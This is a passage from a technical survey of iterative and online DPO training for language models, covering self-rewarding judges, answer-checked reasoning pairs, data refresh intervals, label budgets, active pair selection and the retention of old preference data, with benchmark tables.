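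The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. These figures are not corrected for length, and the average response more than doubled in length over the two rounds.

More surprisingly, the model reportedly became a better judge without further training in judging. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The grading examples made a larger difference. Agreement was only 65.1% without them, so they added 13.6 points, compared with 3.0 from the two DPO rounds together. The wording of the grading instructions mattered even more. With a different five-point scale, the model without grading examples agreed with people only 26.6% of the time, well below chance, presumably because it gave so many responses the same score.

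The improvement in judging doesn't seem dependable. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a version of the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's agreement with human judgements rose from 62.8% to 64.1% after two rounds, then fell to 60.2% after the third and ended at 61.5% after the fourth, below where it started.

A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies an even simpler annotator: the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, and the reference moves forward each round. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

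$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{\log \pi_t/\beta} = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would move to about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. This shifts probability toward the responses that were already most likely, which helps if those tend to be the policy's best responses but reinforces its errors if they don't.

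DPO log-ratios carry more information than that, because they record what an earlier round of preference training changed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used them as labels in a method called DICE. It starts with a policy that has already been through DPO on ordinary preference data. In each round the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and each response gets the score

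$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where π_{t−1} is the latest policy, π_{t−2} is its own reference model and |y| is the response's length. DICE sets α so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. The highest and lowest scores form a pair, the method mixes in some of the original preference data, and the latest policy becomes the next reference.

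The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Zephyr-7B, round 1 | Zephyr-7B, round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs, same reference | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Stored pairs, moving reference | 13.4% | 4.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| Own pairs, policy as judge | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Own pairs, DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

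The starting models had win rates of 12.7% and 18.2%. Moving the reference on stored pairs helped Llama a little and did nothing to prevent Zephyr's collapse in the second round. DICE was clearly better than the alternatives, but much of its improvement came from the length adjustment. On Zephyr, a first round with neither that adjustment nor any original data reached only 13.3%. The researchers tuned β for every method on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so all these figures may be somewhat too high.

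A policy can learn from its own log-ratios, using the implicit reward from the first DPO round to label preferences for the next. If training is exact and uses no length penalty or original data, the next round multiplies the policy's probabilities by the exponential of that same reward, so the new log-ratio ranks responses the same way as the old one. Any gain then comes from applying that ranking to responses the policy now writes, and from the weaker restraint of a moving reference. It is therefore unsurprising that Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

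They also report that the log-ratios agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who got better policies from a separate reward model. The test pairs came from DICE's own first round, where responses had been selected because their log-ratio scores were far apart. That probably favoured the log-ratios, so Zhang and colleagues' result seems the safer guide for a team that has the resources to train a reward model.

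### Checking answers instead of judging them

Yuan and colleagues found that self-judging produced smaller gains in mathematics than in other subjects, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes earlier self-rewarding methods as performing poorly there. For problems with a known answer, a program can label the responses instead.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran DPO in rounds in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Llama-2-70B-chat generated 30 step-by-step solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems, and a program checked each final answer against the known one. Each preference pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution, with up to ten pairs per problem. Every round used new solutions to the same problems and trained from the latest policy, which also served as the reference.

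Plain DPO worked poorly here, so they added a term that rewards the policy for making the chosen solution more probable in absolute terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c\mid x)$$

Here |y_c| is the chosen solution's length in tokens, and α was 1. On GSM8K, plain DPO caused likelihood displacement, meaning that the probability of the chosen solutions fell. With the extra term, it rose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this as the difference between telling correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning and being able to produce correct reasoning.

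The DPO part of the loss has more influence early in training, and the added term has more influence later. For a 200-token solution and β = 0.1, the DPO part initially pushes up the log-probability of the chosen (correct) solution with a weight of 0.05, ten times the added term's 0.005. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows and drops below 0.005 at a margin of about 2.9. After that, the added term contributes more to keeping the correct solution probable.

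The method's accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, was as follows:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| With the added term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
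| With the added term, two rounds | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| With the added term, three rounds | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |

A fourth round on GSM8K added only half a point. To test whether later rounds helped only because they supplied more data, Pang and colleagues ran a single round with twice as many pairs, built from additional solutions by the starting model. It reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. Updating the policy between batches therefore helped more than doubling the first batch, but the second round also changed the reference model, so fresher solutions may not explain the whole difference.

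Answer checks are easy to run and leave little room for dispute, but they test only the final answer, not the reasoning. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and the checker then marks the reasoning behind it as chosen. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose despite this noise. The number of pairs also falls as the policy improves, because a problem with no wrong solutions can't form a pair. The ARC rounds had about 20,000 pairs, then 11,000, then 5,000. The researchers raised the sampling temperature for later rounds, partly hoping to get more wrong solutions.

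Tu and colleagues later showed that such a loop can perform about as well as reinforcement learning with little compute. They ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gradually raising the temperature, with preference pairs made by checking answers to 8,000 MATH problems. The policy averaged 48.2% on five hard maths benchmarks, against 48.8% and 47.7% for two reinforcement learning systems trained from the same base model. Training used a single 80-gigabyte GPU, while the better of those two systems used 32 GPUs for a day and a half.

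How much DPO helps still depends on the starting model. In single-round tests, DPO on pairs labeled by checking answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 56.7% to 63.0%, about as much as DPO with labels from a trained reward model. The same procedure raised Llama 3.1 8B's average only from 25.4% to 25.7%.

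## How often to refresh the data and where to spend labels

Developers can tune the length of a round, which is conveniently measured as the number of policy updates between one sampling of responses and the next. This interval is infinite for offline DPO, 1 for fully online DPO and in between for iterative DPO. A round of 20,000 pairs, trained once in minibatches of 256, has an interval of 78.

New responses and new labels are separate expenses. If a reward model does the labelling, refreshing both takes some computing time. If people do it, labels are often the scarcest resource in the project, and the team also has to decide which responses to label.

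### What each refresh costs

Some of the work in each refresh barely depends on the size of the batch. The team has to load the latest weights into its generation software, brief the annotators, start a new training run and evaluate the result. Splitting the same number of pairs across more rounds means repeating this work more times.

When software does the labelling, idle hardware is the main expense. The GPUs that train the policy wait for responses, and the GPUs that generate responses wait for new weights. Lambert points out that a single very long response can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. Many reinforcement learning systems therefore generate and train at the same time, using responses from slightly older weights. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) shows that the policy may change while it is writing a response and again while the finished response waits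 in a queue. Admitting older responses slowed early training, but a small lag can be worthwhile. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a maximum lag of eight updates worked best.

Human annotators make the queue much longer. If they need a week to label a batch and the policy keeps training on earlier labels, the new pairs are a week out of date when they arrive. Pausing training keeps the pairs on-policy but delays the project by a week. Smaller batches shorten the wait, but Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) observe in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that teams often assemble comparisons in batches because coordinating annotators is expensive.

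A fixed release schedule also limits how often developers can refresh the data. *CoRe* (2026) describes a query rewriter for a large video search service, which developers retrain every week. Each cycle needs a large preference set and has to finish on time, so the developers build the set once per training phase and reuse it for a whole epoch.

It is easy to forget evaluation when budgeting labels. A win rate based on 1,000 human comparisons has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which may be larger than the gain from a short round.

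### How much freshness is enough

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the interval between data refreshes and called the settings between offline and online "semi-online". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. For maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For instruction following, they used 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst responses. They compared DPO with GRPO, which trains on every response sampled for a prompt instead of a single pair.

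| Training | Updates between samplings | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | Never resampled | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
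| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Offline DPO improved roughly half as much as online DPO on all four benchmarks. In maths, sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling before every update. Longer intervals are also more efficient to run, because the generating model's weights stay fixed during each interval and all the prompts for that interval can be processed in parallel.

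Instruction following was more sensitive to the refresh interval. An interval of 10 did nearly as well as fully online training on AlpacaEval 2 but was seven points behind on Arena-Hard, well outside the margin of error. An interval of 100 was too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts and minibatches of 32, the policy at that interval would have trained on the same responses about three times before getting new ones. The number of passes over each batch therefore seems to matter, in addition to the number of updates.

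Freshness explains only part of the gap between offline and online DPO. In the maths runs, the semi-online and online versions updated the reference model whenever they sampled, while the offline version kept it fixed. The *Humanline* experiments showed how much updating the reference model can change results on its own. The instruction-following runs all kept the same reference model, but they lasted up to 1,500 updates, enough for 48 passes over the prompts. The online policy got new responses and labels on every pass, while the offline policy reused its stored ones. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore show how often to refresh when labels are almost free, but leave open how to divide a fixed number of labels.

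In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that division by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on prompts the model had written itself, with PairRM as the annotator. They kept the total number of pairs constant and varied the number per round. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave higher peak performance and more stable training. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round because smaller rounds brought only marginal further gains and made the software harder to run efficiently. That equals the 78-update interval in the earlier example and is close to the 100 updates that worked for maths.

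These runs also updated the reference model each round, so more rounds meant a weaker restraint on the policy. That may explain part of their advantage. It may also have contributed to the large increase in response length that Shen and colleagues noticed during iterative training.

### Learning from every 64 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested frequent refreshing by comparing four ways to collect labels for a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters. All four used a reward model and a form of reinforcement learning, so the paper tested RLHF, not DPO. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements, replaced human annotators. It converted its scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and sampled the labels from them, so the labels were noisy.

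- **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the responses. The researchers label them, train a reward model and then train the policy.
- **Periodic:** the latest policy writes the responses for each round of 25,600 labels. After each round, a new reward model and a new policy train from their original starting points, using all the labels so far.
- **Online:** after every 64 labels, the existing reward model and policy each receive a small update.
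- **Uncertainty-guided:** the same as online, except that the reward model also chooses which responses to compare.

Periodic collection improves as the rounds get shorter, but retraining from scratch each time soon becomes impractical. Incremental updates avoid this problem, but in earlier online algorithms performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. The researchers' algorithm raises or lowers a response's probability according to its estimated chance of beating the other response, minus one half, so the two adjustments within a pair are equal and opposite. They prevented the drop in performance by adding a small positive constant to both adjustments, which favours making sampled responses more probable, much like the extra term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO.

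The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, each of which predicts the probability that one response in a pair will be preferred to the other. The algorithm selects the pair with the most variance in these predictions for labeling. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and a label would add little information. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is closer. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

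All three alternatives did much better than offline collection, and uncertainty-guided collection did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold gain is a measured result. The paper's much larger figure, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rates and projected that one million labels collected their way would match one billion collected offline. For the offline method, that means extending the curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested. Such projections are fragile. The curves have the form

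$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.10 and the projection called for a billion labels, a value of 0.11 with the same win rate at 200,000 labels would cut the requirement to about 460 million.

Even the tenfold figure comes from favourable conditions. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final policies, so a policy could score best by matching that simulator's preferences exactly. The simulator also answered immediately. Using human annotators would require a system that kept supplying them with responses from the latest policy, which changed after every 64 judgements.

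The most relevant result for teams that use DPO is that online updates worked less well without a reward model. The researchers' best attempt without one improved somewhat on offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with the online version that had one. The paper gives few details of these attempts, so a better-tuned version of online DPO might have come closer. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that the reward model supplied the training signal for pairs without labels. After each batch of labels, the policy in that version trained on the pair that had been compared for each prompt, on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and on two more pairs for each of 64 new prompts. Only about a quarter of these pairs had a label.

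### Which pairs to label

Generating an extra response usually costs far less than a human judgement. Han and colleagues therefore recommend generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label gives about a policy's parameters is

$$I = p(1-p)\, g g^{\top}$$

Here p is the probability that the first response wins, and g is the gradient of the difference between the two implicit rewards. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.0475 when one is 95% likely to win. Two nearly identical responses are also about equally likely to win, but for them g is close to zero. The most useful pairs therefore differ in substance and have an uncertain winner. This helps explain why the near-ties in Meta's data were of so little use, since many were probably close in content as well as quality.

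Han and colleagues prove that a matrix of this kind, summed over the chosen pairs, determines how far the final DPO policy falls short of the best one. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, using the matrix to choose pairs required fewer labels than common alternatives. Their method covers only the first round, when all the responses come from the starting policy.

Later rounds may bring smaller gains. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected ones in online DPO, using policies of up to 7 billion parameters and several annotators. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle about 20 times slower. Its one clear benefit was stability. On a harmlessness task, some random runs with Gemma-2B collapsed, with scores on general benchmarks falling by an average of about 10 points,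 while the runs with selected pairs lost almost nothing.

This is consistent with the DeepMind result because the selection rules were very different. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most varied, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The policy already predicts the winner of those pairs with confidence, so p(1−p) is small. The DeepMind method looks for disagreement among many predictors, which requires a purpose-built reward model. *AERO* (2026) also uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to consult the annotator, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past data to steer the policy towards responses whose quality is uncertain. A team without such tools loses little by choosing at random. The twentyfold slowdown also matters less when people do the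 labelling, since their time may cost far more than the extra computation.

### Making a label count more than once

In ordinary DPO, each label trains the policy on one pair. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) also uses each label to train a separate reward model, which then labels many more pairs. The policy trains by online DPO with the reward model as annotator. At intervals, a trusted annotator labels a small selection of pairs, and both models train on those labels. The reward model never trains on its own labels, so its mistakes don't feed back into it directly.

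Most of the tests of D2PO used small models and artificial tasks with a known scoring rule, such as including as many words as possible from a list. The trusted annotator provided between 1,000 and 4,000 labels during training, and the reward model added 16 to 32 times as many. On the word-list task, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a score that online DPO needed 300 to reach. It also did better on a task scored by two language models' probabilities, and reached the maximum score sooner on a task that rewarded distinct nouns. It showed no clear gain on arithmetic. With Llama-2-7B and 500 GPT-4 labels, which cost about $60, D2PO made faster progress on ordinary chat prompts but had no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval 2.

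Keeping the reward model up to date was essential. Singhal and colleagues trained a fixed reward model on 50,000 labels and tracked its accuracy on the policy's latest responses. On the word-list and arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell at times to around 50%, no better than guessing. The updated reward models remained useful throughout with far fewer labels. Using the policy's own log-ratios instead of a separate reward model failed on two of the four artificial tasks and did poorly on a third.

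People can also correct an automatic annotator instead of replacing it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with a dataset that GPT-4o has labelled and look for its probable mistakes:

1. Train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then score the same pairs with it.
2. Rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. A label that contradicts the patterns in the rest of the data ends up near the bottom.
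3. Reverse the labels at the very bottom automatically, and send the next group to people.
4. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs with strong agreement. Leave out the doubtful pairs.
5. Repeat with the new reward model, and finally use it to label the whole dataset for DPO.

People labelled only 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% in a set of forum-post summaries. The table gives the resulting DPO policies' win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge:

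| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on probable mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels worked better than the same number of random ones. They also outperformed a full set of human labels, perhaps because the method leaves out noisy pairs. On the dialogue data, the reward model's agreement with human labels rose from 74.7% to 91.8%. Agreement was far lower for Anthropic's own reward model, so the test labels may have been cleaner than ordinary human judgements.

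Finding the mistakes helped little without also repeating the human labels and removing doubtful pairs. After five rounds on the dialogue data, the reward model's accuracy was 87.7% with the full method. Without those two steps it was 75.8%, practically the same as with no human labels. Spreading the human labels over several rounds gave up to 4.2 points more than using them all at once, because each new reward model exposed different mistakes. Splitting them more finely brought no clear benefit, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches.

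### A budget of 20,000 labels

Suppose a team can pay for 20,000 human comparisons. After each round, it uses 1,000 of them to compare the new policy with the previous one. It trains on the rest in one pass, with minibatches of 64. Annotators complete 2,000 comparisons a day, and each round needs two more days for generation and training.

| | One round | Four rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
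| Labels spent on evaluation | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Labels in each training batch | 19,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Updates between samplings | 297 | 63 | 16 |
| Total working days | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Final error in a simple model | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The last row is calculated from Kim and colleagues' formula for fresh batches, with the unknown constants set to 1 and the starting policy at a distance of 4 from the ideal. Coverage is set to its worst possible value, which is e^(2r) at distance r.

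In this model, a single large batch can't make up for poor coverage. With four rounds, the error is 0.86 after the first and 0.037 after the second, so most of the benefit comes from refreshing once. The ten-round plan has batches a quarter as large, so its error floor is twice as high. These batches also have fewer than the roughly 3,000 labels the theory requires at this distance, so the guarantee wouldn't strictly apply. Training on the earlier pairs as well would lower the floor.

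The exact errors mean little for a real language model, but practical considerations support the same conclusion. With four rounds, the data is refreshed every 63 updates, more often than the 100-update interval that was enough for maths. Ten rounds would use half the labels on evaluation, though the team could recover some of those labels by also training on the comparisons between old and new policies, as Meta did for Llama 2's reward models.

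The team could also refresh responses more often than it collects human labels. Following D2PO, it could collect human labels in four rounds and use them to keep a reward model up to date. Between rounds, the policy could generate new responses every 5 or 10 updates, and the reward model could label them.

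## Which past preference data to keep

After several rounds, a team has to decide which of its old preference pairs to train the next policy on. Meta took its 2024 Llama 3 chat models through six rounds. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the available preference data but ran DPO mostly on the latest batches, because their responses were closer to what the policy in training would write.

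An old comparison between two clumsy emails can still help a reward model score the emails the policy writes today. Under DPO, training on the same pair would mostly change the probability of text the policy no longer writes, and making the less clumsy email more probable may even make the policy worse.

The pairs that DPO leaves out still influence Llama 3. In each round, Meta used its latest chat model to generate 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from the annotation archive, used the reward model to select the best one, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected responses before running DPO. Old judgements could therefore influence the new policy through the reward model's selections. A team that copies the DPO half of the rule but has no reward model loses this influence.

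The rule's main risk is that the latest batch may underrepresent some of the tasks the model should be able to do. As Llama 3 improved, Meta made the annotators' prompts harder and aimed them at the model's weak areas, so tasks it already did well could become scarce. Some categories were already small. Multilingual conversations made up about 5.2% of the comparisons, which would be roughly 520 pairs across all languages in a batch of 10,000. Meta used the latest batches from several capabilities, which probably helped, but it published no comparison between this rule and the alternatives.

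### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

Meta had already run into this problem with Llama 2, whose early versions each trained only on the best responses from the version before. The third version was better overall but worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, which the team noticed by reading its poems. Later versions trained on top-scoring responses from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report a considerable improvement but give no figures.

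The third version never trained on the first version's poems, so it could learn about rhyme only from what the second version wrote. It had not overwritten anything, because every version started from the same base model. When a policy instead continues from its latest weights, new training may change parameters that an old skill depends on.

The Llama 2 evidence applies only indirectly to DPO, because Meta was selecting single responses for the model to imitate. A good poem is worth imitating regardless of which version of the model wrote it. A preference pair also contains a rejected response, and lowering that response's probability achieves little once the policy has stopped producing it. The Llama 2 evidence therefore supports keeping good old responses more strongly than keeping old pairs.

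### What DPO forgets

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured what happens under DPO when a later stage leaves out the earlier data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one kind of preference and then on another, using the first-stage model as the new reference. They updated only small added matrices (LoRA adapters), leaving the original weights unchanged.

After each stage they scored held-out pairs for both preferences, always using the original model as the reference. The margin in the table is the average difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is higher under the policy than under the original model, so 50% means no overall change.

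| Dataset | Order of training | Margin on the earlier preference | Accuracy on the earlier preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| Anthropic dialogue | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
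| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

The worst case lost more than two-thirds of its margin, while in UltraFeedback each preference strengthened the other. Forgetting therefore depends heavily on what the new data contains. In the fifth row, the average margin doubled even though accuracy fell by ten points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. A team that monitors old pairs should look at both accuracy and average margin.

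The researchers also found that the two datasets pushed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions in every case. They take this as a sign that forgetting comes more from drift, or from no longer training on the old data, than from direct conflict between the datasets. This is fairly weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space of 84 million trainable parameters are close to perpendicular.

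The experiment scores only stored responses, so it can't show how much worse the policy's generated answers became. It also changes the preference between stages, which is a harsher test than an ordinary loop where the annotators' standards stay the same. The experiment demonstrates the problem, but no run keeps any first-stage pairs, so it doesn't test whether keeping them would help.

### Five retention policies

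Suppose a team collects 10,000 new pairs in each of six rounds and makes one pass over its training set per round. The table compares five ways to use the archive. The last two add 2,500 stored pairs to each new batch, drawn either from all earlier rounds or from a permanent set.

| Policy | Fresh pairs in round six | Forgetting | Balance | Pairs processed over six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 100% | Skills missing from the batch can fade | Whatever the round collected | 60,000 |
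| Everything | 17% | Least likely | Old pairs outnumber new ones | 210,000 |
| Window of two rounds | 50% | Skills can fade one round later | Average of two rounds | 110,000 |
| Sample from each round | 80% | Some of everything, but rare skills are thin | Adjustable with quotas | 72,500 |
| Fresh pairs plus a permanent set | 80% | Protects what is in the set | Chosen by the team | 75,000 |

The forgetting column also depends on which weights the policy starts from each round. If it restarts from its initial weights, it learns only from the current training set. If it continues from its latest weights, it has trained on every batch even under the latest-only rule, though it has had the most time to forget what it learned from the earliest ones.

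Pang and colleagues trained on only the latest batch of preference pairs in their reasoning experiments. They say that including pairs from earlier rounds might have improved the results further, but leave this to future work. Their loop had some protection against forgetting because it reused the same problems every round, which would not be true of a loop that keeps only the latest batch and also changes its prompts.

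Dong and colleagues describe a loop in which each round runs DPO on any starting dataset plus all the pairs collected so far. In practice, they continued training the policy from its latest weights, so it was trained on the same data in the order it was collected. The statistical argument for keeping every pair is that if all annotators share one fixed reward function, each pair is evidence about it, whatever its age. This argument is weaker when the annotation guidelines change, and it doesn't establish whether a small batch of new pairs can still steer training when old pairs outnumber it five to one.

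*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) comes closest to testing a short window of past data. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, solved maths problems by writing Python code and reading the results. For each problem, the researchers collected 20 solutions from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's policy, then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. With this mixture, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.1% to 49.1% after the first round, 49.7% after the second and 51.2% after the third. When all the solutions came from the current policy, the third round did not improve accuracy.

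The researchers attribute the difference to variety. The share of correct solutions rose from 47% to 76% over the rounds, and the solutions became more alike. The result shows that slightly off-policy responses can be useful, but the researchers kept the old *model* and used it to write new solutions to new problems. A window of stored pairs might not work as well.

There is even less evidence on sampling from every round. In Wolf and colleagues' reward-model experiments, such a sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) lists several more selective rules that researchers have tried in reinforcement learning, including replaying verified solutions and giving older data lower priority. None of them prioritizes problems that the policy used to solve and now fails. A DPO team could easily try that, because it only requires running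 the policy on old prompts.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, describes a "Rehearsal DPO" dataset built to restore abilities that earlier training stages had weakened. It covers maths, safety, instruction following, science and several languages. The prompts came from existing datasets. Several open models wrote new responses to each prompt, and a judge model compared the responses two at a time and ranked them by number of wins. No model from the judge's own family wrote responses, in case the judge favoured answers from related models. The pairs are off-policy, but the team can choose exactly which skills they cover.

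A policy makes six passes over a permanent set that appears in all six rounds, and Pipano and colleagues saw win rates fall as a policy made more passes over the same pairs. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses from time to time would reduce the repetition.

No published experiment seems to have compared these policies under DPO with everything else equal. A fair comparison would need the same number of pairs and updates in every run, the same rules for the reference model and starting weights, and tests of both new and old skills. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports a related result for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It sampled eight solutions per problem once and trained only on those. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 44.2% after 1,259 small-batch updates and 41.9% after 157 large-batch ones. Old samples evidently stay useful for a long time in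 that setting. But the labels come from checking answers, so they never go out of date, and the comparison changes the batch size as well as the staleness.

### One old pair, five choices

A team doesn't have to choose between using an old pair exactly as it is and throwing it away. Suppose that in the first round an annotator compared two birthday poems of 50 tokens each and preferred the one that rhymed. The original policy wrote both. Three rounds later, the log-probabilities are:

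| | Rhyming poem (chosen) | Unrhymed poem (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −50 | −50 |
| Latest policy | −60 | −75 |

Developers often store the reference model's log-probabilities with each pair to save computation. These values are correct if the reference is still the original policy, but they need to be recomputed if the reference has changed. Suppose the reference is still the original policy, and a pair has log-ratios of −10 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the margin is 1.5, and the loss gradient with respect to each response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.018.

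If the team has moved the reference forward to the latest policy, it has to recompute the values. Both log-ratios become zero and the weight rises to 0.05, almost three times what it was, even though the policy has already learned the preference. Keeping old pairs while moving the reference therefore trains the policy on the same preferences again every round. Teams that work on maths are likely to face this problem, because moving the reference can improve maths performance a great deal. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.9% to 83.9%.

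**The team can measure how likely both responses are now.** The latest policy gives the rhyming poem an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the unrhymed one −1.5. To interpret these numbers, the team should sample a few new poems for the same prompt. If the new poems average between −0.8 and −1.1, both old poems fall below the normal range. Liu and colleagues found that stored pairs with the lowest averages made worse training data, so average log-probability is a reasonable first filter.

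An unlikely rejected response usually means that training has worked. An unlikely chosen response is harder to interpret. The policy may now write better poems or may have forgotten how to rhyme, and the only way to tell is to read the new poems.

**Reweight the pair.** A true importance weight would multiply the two changes in probability, e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁵. The result is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which amounts to deleting the pair. A gentler method comes from Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO* (weighted preference optimization). They imagine sampling pairs from the current policy and keeping only those that the dataset happens to contain. Each stored pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities, so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response. Since whole-response probabilities are tiny and vary enormously, the weight uses an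 average over tokens:

$$\log w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log p_t(y_t) - \log \bar p_t\big), \qquad \bar p_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)^2$$

Here T is the response's length in tokens, y_t is its token at position t, and p_t(v) is the policy's probability of token v at that position. p̄_t is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. Subtracting log p̄_t keeps the weights of new responses close to 1, even when the policy is unsure what to write. If log p̄_t averages −0.9 for both poems, their weights are e⁻⁰·³ = 0.74 and e⁻⁰·⁶ = 0.55, and the pair counts 0.41 times as much as a new one.

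Ackermann and colleagues point out that WPO's weighting doesn't properly correct for off-policy data, because it ignores how likely the responses were under the policy that wrote them. It would be correct only if that policy had given every response the same probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, and it works even when nobody knows which model wrote a response.

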